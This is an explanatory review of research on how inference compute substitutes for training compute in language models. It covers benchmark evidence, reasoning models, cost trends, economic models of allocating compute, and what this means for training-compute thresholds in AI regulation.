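The second approach needs no curve. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it for what they call post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run. They defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained optimally with compute C.
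2. Measure the performance of such a model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The team ran no experiments and worked from published results, so it could often give only a lower bound on the gain. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the gain is more than 26. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier choosing among 100 solutions beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had no verifier and took 26 times as much compute to train.

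| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Inference compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
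| Agent that searches and reflects on failures (LATS) | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5. Several leave inference compute unchanged, unlike the techniques in the 2023 table. For example, learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic by shifting the whole equal-performance curve rather than moving the model along it.

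For the others, the gain and the inference multiple don't directly give an exchange rate between training and inference compute. The multiple compares the enhanced model with the same model unenhanced, but the larger model it replaces also uses more compute per token. The verifier system uses 200 times as much compute as one answer from the small model, and one answer from the large model uses 26 times as much. The system therefore uses about eight times as much inference compute as the large model, but 26 times less training compute. For AlphaCode, Davidson and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter model with a million samples beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples, though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much training compute. That is 1.5 orders of magnitude more samples for each order of magnitude less training compute. In FLOP, the increase is only about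 0.75 orders of magnitude, because each sample from the small model takes about 31 times less compute.

### Why the gains are often too high

The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the choice of models. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM family, in which models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were all trained on 780 billion tokens. The largest had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, so it was weaker than a model trained with that much compute could have been. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have reached the same loss with a little under 60% of the compute. That alone would lower the gain from 9 to about 5.

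Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using a 52-billion-parameter model from a different family, and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Few of these tests were mathematical, which also lowers the figure. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model without chain of thought did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

That failure points to a general weakness. If extra training barely improves a score, any technique that does improve it gets an enormous estimated gain. Fitting a straight line to the scores of three PaLM models put the gain from the cleaned scientific text at 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, or 1.2 million with majority voting added. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible and reported safer lower bounds. The gain has no meaning when no plain model can do the task, as with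 many tasks for agents.

Selection also biases the estimates upward. Developers of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best, and the estimates usually use the largest gain among the available comparisons on each test. The estimates are less useful for ranking enhancements than for showing that some that require little compute can improve performance as much as a tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

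They also give some evidence on combining techniques. Adding majority voting to the cleaned text raised the estimated gain from 5 to 12 on a science test, but only from 5 to 6 on grade-school mathematics, using at least 16 times as much inference compute in both cases. AlphaCode's developers added six improvements to a 1-billion-parameter model, and its solve rate with 1,000 samples rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for the whole rise. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining several enhancements is usually far below the product of their separate gains, but few studies report both the combined and separate gains. To settle this, researchers would need to test each technique alone and then in combination on one well-proportioned model family.

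### Estimates for reasoning models

Both 2023 studies predate reasoning models. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied compute-equivalent gain to the first reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute a conventional model would have needed to match the reasoning model that succeeded it. OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across this test and two mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on about 10.

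The effects of training a model to reason and letting it think for longer can be roughly separated for Anthropic's models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without extended thinking. Without it, the model already had about half of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, so each change was worth a factor of about three. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

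Ho and Berg also report that the newer model generated two to three times as many tokens without extended thinking, and that extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Together that is 20 to 60 times as many tokens for a gain of about 10. Under the Chinchilla rule, a conventional model with ten times the training compute would be about 3.2 times larger, so the reasoning model would use 6 to 19 times as much inference compute as that model. That is 0.8 to 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, close to the 2023 rule of thumb. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because gains anywhere from 1 to 100 would fit almost any rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared a larger set of released models and obtained a rate similar to the 2023 one.

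The gain also depended on the benchmark. Reasoning gave essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. It helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because developers find it harder to check such answers and train on them.

Reasoning models further complicate these estimates because compute used for reinforcement learning trades off against inference compute at its own rate. Ord estimated that rate from OpenAI's published charts for o1. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that pace, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

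Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this argument relies on slopes estimated from a few data points, and that training methods have probably improved since. In one comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch AI still agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, adding inference often takes less compute than adding reinforcement learning.

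Even at Ord's rate, early increases in reinforcement learning saved many tokens for little extra training compute, because they started from such a small amount. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the compute of the main run. Total training compute rises by only 9%, and the model needs about a third as many tokens for the same score. If reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as the main run, the same tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for the same reduction in tokens.

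## What released models show

Companies that test AI models now publish each model's score and the number of tokens it used. Researchers can use this data to look for the trade-off in models that people use, including ones far too expensive to train as an experiment. But these comparisons are uncontrolled, because two released models with different training compute usually also differ in age, data and design.

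### Sorting test runs by training compute and tokens

Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparison covers GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla divided training compute, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, into bands half an order of magnitude wide, and token counts into eight bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Each point is the average of the ten best scores in one combination of bands, and the points from one training band form a curve of score against tokens.

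The exchange rate comes from comparing the points where two of these curves reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached that score with 111,300 tokens in total, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25.

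The difference in compute is smaller still, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so 14.4 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Real models can be far from that rule. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, so for a pair like that, 14.4 times as many tokens would take about ten times as much inference compute.

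The width of the bands adds more uncertainty. Two models from bands nominally ten times apart can differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 32, so the exchange rate could be between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude in tokens per order of magnitude in training compute.

The comparison may also mix conventional models with reasoning models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model answered every question once, the totals come to about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. A conventional model that explains its answer briefly typically uses about 560, and a reasoning model about 8,100. In that case, the models with less training compute had also been trained to reason at length, and the figure of 14.4 reflects that training as well as the extra tokens.

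### How far extra tokens keep helping

On all four tests, the average of the best scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Ruiloba Portilla found the same pattern among models from every half-year period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. On AIME and HLE, the number of tokens at which the best score occurred grew over time.

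These curves connect different models, and a weak model that produces long outputs also lands in the highest token band, so the decline at the right-hand end doesn't show that any one model got worse by thinking longer. Following a single model as its budget grows is more informative. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there.

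The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual published level to the new limit. The last column divides that gain by the budget increase in orders of magnitude to put the results on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
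| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget limit. The gain looks small only because the budget grew by just over a third. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were also still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. HealthBench scores had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

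Results varied widely between models. On the FrontierMath set, which had only 12 problems, the older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. Across the benchmarks, newer models also solved tasks that older ones did not solve reliably at any budget tested. For those tasks, the exchange rate between training and inference compute cannot be measured within the tested range.

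McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. This scoring resembles pass@k. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Their token counts also include input tokens, which take less chip time than output tokens. The results are therefore better evidence that published runs can stop too early than of how much a user gains from the extra compute.

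Charts from model releases in 2026 show smaller gains between settings of the same product. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort on its Intelligence Index, which averages several tests. From the lowest level to the highest, output grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score rose from 58 to 66. The last step raised the score by one point and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

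More effort can lower a score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 5 did worse at its maximum setting on two tests, including an index of coding agents. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the coding benchmark FrontierCode, expects this when a test also rewards making only the necessary changes. At high effort, Opus 5 tends to rewrite the surrounding code when a small fix would do.

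### Two models from one family

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids differences in age. Ruiloba Portilla took each model's score at low and high reasoning effort and calculated how much the score rose for each tenfold increase in tokens. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, it also gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, where a model handles simulated customer-service requests using tools, the smaller model gained more.

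The larger model's advantage in this respect tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, though ranking the benchmarks by advantage didn't give exactly the same order as ranking them by difficulty. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can already score well on the easier problems without further scaling.

The measurements point against Ruiloba Portilla's further conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. If the larger model gains more from extra tokens, the smaller one falls further behind as both budgets grow. When the larger model gains 5.15 times as much from the same percentage increase in tokens, the smaller one would need about 140,000 times as many tokens to match what the larger one gains from ten times as many. On SciCode, extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training, and it is a better one on tau2-bench. This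 fits what Snell and colleagues found when they sorted questions by difficulty.

The figure of 5.15 is uncertain because each slope comes from only two points. If the smaller model's gain is close to zero, a small error in that gain also changes the ratio greatly.

### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

The best-known evidence on how reinforcement learning trades off against inference is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1. Accuracy on AIME rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used to answer in the other. Both charts have logarithmic horizontal axes without numbers.

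Ord used the slopes of these charts to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Each compute axis covers about two orders of magnitude, which a later version with labels confirmed. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. For example, a rise from 33% to 66% for reinforcement learning and from 20% to 80% for inference gives a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

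Other charts partly support the estimate.

- OpenAI's training chart for o3, the successor to o1, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that its axis probably shows reinforcement learning alone, because a model with 10,000 times less *total* training would hardly have scored 25%.
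- The same chart puts o3 at ten times the reinforcement learning compute of o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. That is half an order of magnitude of inference for one of reinforcement learning, as Ord's rule predicts.
- GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3. This is much weaker support, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and infers a tenfold increase from the rule itself.

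The inference chart shows the effect of longer thinking, but o1 gained much less from repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The vote added 9 points for 64 times the compute, though a score that starts at 74% has less room to rise.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had earlier tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers in a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He compared it with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was probably developed from. He attributed the gain at an equal number of tokens to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer answers.

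| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the improvement to each source. Ord attributes a larger share to longer answers because the newer model, even with extended thinking off, writes about twice as much as its predecessor, and Ord counts the benefit of the extra text as inference.

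The division is still somewhat artificial, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of answers up to 30 times as long, and nothing in the data suggests that the older model could have gained 28 points just by writing more. Similarly, the factor of 10,000 comes from comparing two slopes for a model that has already learned to reason, so it doesn't imply that a model with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning could catch up by thinking 100 times longer.

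Ord also extends the estimate to the main training run. If 100 times more compute in that run is worth 1,000 times more inference, matching it with reinforcement learning alone would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This figure combines two rough rates, so their errors multiply. Using Jones's rate for Hex, which is 225 times more inference instead of 1,000, lowers it to about 50,000 times.

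### Epoch AI's reply and the falling cost of a given score

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected to the small number of data points and noted that early reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that OpenAI had no strong reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI also cites a newer method with more than twice the slope of an older one. That result comes from much smaller experiments, but doubling the slope in large models would close the gap that Ord measured.

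The reply also disputes how long high inference costs last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three over eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

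Epoch AI expects the decline to slow eventually, since very small models may never handle complicated tasks well. Some of the decline may also be an illusion, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

A broader dataset gives a similar rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on GPQA Diamond, AIME problems and a software test by token prices at the time, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, whose prices should contain little profit, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year.

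Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. Ord and Epoch AI therefore describe different customers. Someone who always wants the best model faces rising bills, while someone content with last year's ability pays much less each year.

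Other estimates of the decline vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gave a factor of 32,000, and leaving out one score level, where the expensive o1 distorted the trend, gave 27. All three figures indicate that the cost is falling, but they vary too much to be of much use for planning.

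A new model can lower the cost of reaching a given score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 53 for both models, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. The comparison doesn't include training compute, so it can't show whether Astra uses fewer tokens because of more training or better training.

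Whether the two models perform equally also depends on the version of the index. Fable 5.1 had scored 66 a week earlier, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the tests in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the older version, so the two models would not have been on the same equal-performance curve under those tests.

### Smaller models trained on more text

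Released models also show how developers have divided their training compute between model size and training text. For each model whose size and amount of training text are known, Ruiloba Portilla calculated the optimal size for the same compute under the Chinchilla rule. The ratio of actual to optimal size fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months.

At a fixed training budget, a model 0.58 times the size can train on 1.72 times as much text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters roughly triples each year. A developer who started at 20 tokens per parameter and followed the trend would reach about 60 after one year and 180 after two. We would expect this trend if developers were planning for heavy use.

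Part of the trend also arises because Ruiloba Portilla counted only the parameters that are active for each token in mixture-of-experts models. By that count, gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion parameters, although it stores 117 billion. As more developers adopt this design, the measured size falls even if the models store as many parameters as before. The sample also leaves out models whose developers don't publish these figures.

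### Age, better methods and top scores

The largest problem with comparing released models is that they come from different years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3 each year. If the models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the GPQA comparison were, on average, a year newer than those trained with 10²⁵, the gap among models of the same age would be about 43 times instead of 14. If they were a year older, it would be about 5 times.

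Averaging the ten best runs creates a second distortion, because bands contain different numbers of runs. If scores in two bands follow the same bell curve, but the first band has 100 runs and the second has 20, the ten best runs average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in the first band and about 0.8 in the second. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the first band looks 9 or 10 points better only because it has more runs. Developers also select results. The GPT-6 Astra announcement gives each model's highest score at any effort setting, so readers can't tell how much inference compute a given score took.

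The data are also sparse once divided by training compute, tokens and date, and most of the training figures for closed models are outside estimates with wide margins of error. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges both problems, and adds that the tests are weighted towards science and questions with checkable answers. A developer could get a much cleaner measurement from a single family of models. It could train five or six sizes by the same method, stop each one at many token limits, and plot the limits at which they reach the same score.

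### What follows for rules based on training compute

Several laws and proposals set thresholds based on the compute used to train AI models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship programme hosted Ruiloba Portilla's project, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If inference compute can replace training compute, a model below a threshold could perform like one above it.

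In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. This assumes that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. Few users could afford this for every task, but someone might do it for a handful of important ones. Ord thought the main limit was that many techniques plateau. In a later version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude and that inference scaling could "complicate" thresholds.

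Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful because more training gave higher scores at every token budget and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. The corrected exchange rate makes this slightly less reassuring. If one order of magnitude of training compute is equivalent to 1.16 orders of inference compute rather than 1.4, a 10,000-fold increase in tokens would match 3.4 orders of training compute rather than 2.9. How much inference can add then depends on where scores plateau, which McFadyen and colleagues found can be well beyond the token budgets of ordinary tests. Repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla left out, could move the plateaus further still. Ruiloba Portilla recommends setting thresholds with some allowance for what inference can add.

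Counting inference in the threshold would be difficult because the result would depend on how someone uses a model, not only on the model. Ord suggests a lower limit for models trained in long reasoning as a possible compromise, but notes that this makes the rule more complicated.

Ruiloba Portilla finds a second concern harder to dismiss. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model of similar size on the results, and repeat, much as expert iteration does in board games. Cheap inference makes this more practical, though benchmark data can't show whether developers are doing it. A rule that counts only the FLOP of the final training run would miss the compute used to produce the data.

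## Economic models of the best split

A developer who knows the exchange rate between training and inference compute can calculate how to divide a budget between them. The simplest models fix the number and quality of the answers and minimize total cost. Models that include revenue also let the developer choose the quality of the answers, based on what customers would pay.

### The equal-spending rule

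In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models of the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens. Training uses three times as much compute per token as inference, so training such a model took about as much compute as running inference on 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI argued in its essay on allocating compute that there was a good reason for training and a year of inference to use such similar amounts.

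Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and it can get equally good answers with ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference compute. Making that change reduces its total from 101 units to 20. Whenever one of the two amounts is much larger than the other, the company can save compute by reducing the larger one and increasing the smaller one.

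For other exchange rates, suppose that *b* orders of magnitude of training compute replace *a* orders of magnitude of inference compute. Let T be the training compute and I all the inference compute over the model's life. Cutting training by bx orders of magnitude and raising inference by ax leaves quality unchanged, and the total becomes

10^(−bx) × T + 10^(ax) × I

At x = 0, this total changes at a rate proportional to aI − bT. If T and I are already the cheapest combination, the rate must be zero, so aI = bT and

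training's share = T/(T + I) = a/(a + b)

The next table applies the rule to rates from board games and from the 2023 comparison of techniques. The last column shows how much more compute an equal split uses than the split that reaches the same quality with the least compute.

| Trade-off | Orders of magnitude of inference for training | Training's share | Extra compute if split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
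| Hex | 1.18 for 1 | 54% | 0.3% |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1.45 for 1 | 59% | 2% |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 6 for 3 | 67% | 6% |
| Overtraining | 0.7 for 1.2 | 37% | 4% |

A developer that doesn't know the exact rate at which training compute can replace inference compute loses little by splitting its budget equally between them. For the best split to be as uneven as ten to one, one order of magnitude of training compute would have to replace either ten orders of magnitude of inference compute or a tenth of one. Epoch AI found no evidence of such extreme rates. The case for an equal split also requires the trade-off to hold only near the developer's current plan, not over many orders of magnitude.

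### How the number of queries changes the plan

If the exchange rate between training and inference compute is constant, the share of compute used for inference stays the same even as the number of queries grows, because the developer trains the model more and uses less compute on each query.

Suppose there are Q queries and each uses i units of compute, so I = Q × i. With s = a/b as the exchange rate, fixed quality means that i is proportional to T^(−s). The best plan still has T = sI, which gives

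T ∝ Q^(1/(1+s)) and i ∝ Q^(−s/(1+s))

At a one-for-one rate, both exponents have a size of one half, so a hundred times more queries call for 10 times more training compute and 10 times less inference compute per query. At the rate for Hex, the same increase in queries calls for 8.3 times more training compute and 12 times less inference compute per query.

The 10-billion-parameter example model uses equal amounts of compute on training and inference when it gives 600 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If training and inference compute trade off at a one-for-one rate, this split meets that demand with the least total compute.

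| Answers | Best training (FLOP) | Best inference per answer | Total | Total with the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 600 million | 1.2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

At 60 million answers, the example model and the version with a tenth of its training compute used the same total compute, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A model between the two, trained with 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, would need only 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total.

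Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. If training and inference compute trade off one for one, serving ten times as many queries requires 3.2 times as much compute, so supply could keep up if developers cut the compute per query by a factor of 3.2 every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. Either the savings are coming too slowly, or lower costs are increasing use further.

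### When the rule fails

The last row of the table above may be unattainable. It allows 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, enough for a model with 1 billion parameters, but the corrected loss formula implies that a model this small can't match the example model, however much text it trains on. If overtraining is the developer's only way to save inference compute, the model of equal quality that uses the least total compute has about 2.35 billion parameters and trains on 4.75 trillion tokens. Training then takes 19% of the total, and saving another 1% of inference compute requires 4.3% more training compute. The rule still holds if it uses this local rate, but the rate is far from one for one. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way for its conclusion to be wrong. If developers exhaust every known way to save inference compute, inference could dominate the total unless someone finds new ways.

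Uncertain demand doesn't change the best plan much, but it can make the actual split between training and inference compute very uneven. A developer that wants the lowest expected total compute should plan for average demand. Suppose a product is equally likely to give 10 million or 1 billion answers, an average of 505 million. At a one-for-one rate, the developer should train with 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Inference will then use 2% as much compute as training if the product gives 10 million answers, and twice as much as training if it gives 1 billion.

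Long contracts add to this problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the reserved chips, so using them for more training would add little to its costs.

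A shorter model lifetime has the same effect as lower demand. If a developer expects to replace a model after one year instead of two, it should plan for half as many queries and, at a one-for-one rate, 29% less training compute, while the split between training and inference stays the same. But if a competitor makes the model obsolete earlier than expected, the developer will have spent too much on training.

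Memory traffic makes a FLOP of inference more expensive than a FLOP of training, so the rule should apply to spending rather than FLOP. If an inference FLOP costs four times as much and the exchange rate is one for one, the rule splits spending equally, which puts 80% of the FLOP into training. Long answers also change the exchange rate, because the KV cache grows with the answer and reading it makes each further token more expensive. If ten times more inference FLOP per answer cost 25 times as much, a one-for-one rate in FLOP would become 1.4 for 1 in money, and training's share of spending would rise from 50% to 58%.

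### Adding customers who care about price and quality

The equal-spending rule doesn't determine how good a model to build. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, addressed this in an appendix to a later version of the paper. Their developer has a fixed compute budget for training and inference, and chooses the model size N, training tokens D and price per token P to maximize

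profit = t × (P − 2N) − 6ND

where t is the number of tokens sold and P is in units of compute. Sales depend on quality and price:

t = t₀ × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^(−r) × P^(−h)

The expression in brackets is the part of the loss that training can reduce. Lowering it by 1% raises sales by about r%, and raising the price by 1% lowers sales by about h%. The model uses values of r of at least 7, because reducible loss falls so slowly with compute that more training wouldn't increase profit if r were smaller.

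| r | h | Most profitable tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | close to the Chinchilla ratio |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 times the Chinchilla ratio |
| 10 | 2.4 | about 100 times at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and rising with compute |

Price sensitivity (h) determines how much of the revenue goes to serving. With unlimited compute, the most profitable price would be h/(h − 1) times the serving cost. Serving would then take 9% of revenue when h is 1.1 and half when h is 2, so a smaller model is much more attractive at the higher sensitivity.

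Overtraining also uses up text sooner. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 10²⁷ FLOP for training needs 58 trillion tokens of text. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute requires 129 trillion. A developer with 100 trillion tokens would therefore be limited by compute in the first case and by text in the second. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that about 400 trillion tokens of public text are usable, after filtering and allowing for repetition. They expected a single training run to use all of it by about 2028, or a year earlier with fivefold overtraining.

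After that, a developer could keep enlarging the model without adding text. With 300 trillion tokens, the loss formula implies that this could match the gain from up to two orders of magnitude of balanced scaling, but it would take two to three orders of magnitude more training compute. All of that increase would come from added parameters, so each token at inference would also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Such a model would be better suited to answering a few valuable questions than to running a popular product.

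### A theory of profitable training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, start from individual customers. Each customer buys tokens only if the model's quality q is above a personal threshold, for instance because the model can then do all the tasks the customer cares about. The price at which a monopolist can sell t tokens is

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t, with f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ

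where ω and δ are positive constants. The first term is the most that anyone will pay for a token, and the second lowers the price as sales grow. The exponent γ describes how quickly customers lose interest in further improvements. At γ = −1, the highest price rises in proportion to each gain in quality. At γ = 0, f(q) becomes the logarithm of q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. Above zero, the price levels off.

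Costs come from the usual approximations, divided by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, E:

cost = (6ND + 2Nt) / E

For any given model, the most profitable price is halfway between the serving cost and the most any customer would pay. If that maximum is $10 per million tokens and serving costs $2, the monopolist charges $6. If better training raises the maximum to $12 and the serving cost stays the same, the best price rises to $7 and sales rise by 25%. Revenue minus serving costs then grows by 56%, which the developer can weigh against the cost of the extra training.

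Hao and Merrill set quality equal to the smaller of a·N^α and b·D^β, so extra text is useless without extra parameters, and extra parameters are useless without extra text. This simplifies the mathematics but rules out overtraining. The best ratio of text to parameters stays the same however many tokens the company sells. The theory can therefore estimate how much to spend on training, but not how to use training to save inference compute.

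Hao and Merrill derive two main results:

- If text is plentiful, cheaper compute justifies more spending on training. When E doubles, the most profitable training budget in dollars grows by at most a factor of 2 if γ is 0, and at most 3.6 if γ is −1.
- If text is limited to D tokens, the best model size is fixed too, and training spending grows as D²/E. Twice as much text quadruples it, while twice as many FLOP per dollar halve it, because the same training run simply becomes cheaper.

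The second result depends heavily on the rule for quality. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, under the Chinchilla formula, a developer without new text can still improve a model by enlarging it. Cheaper compute could therefore still lead to larger training runs.

### Is training growing too fast?

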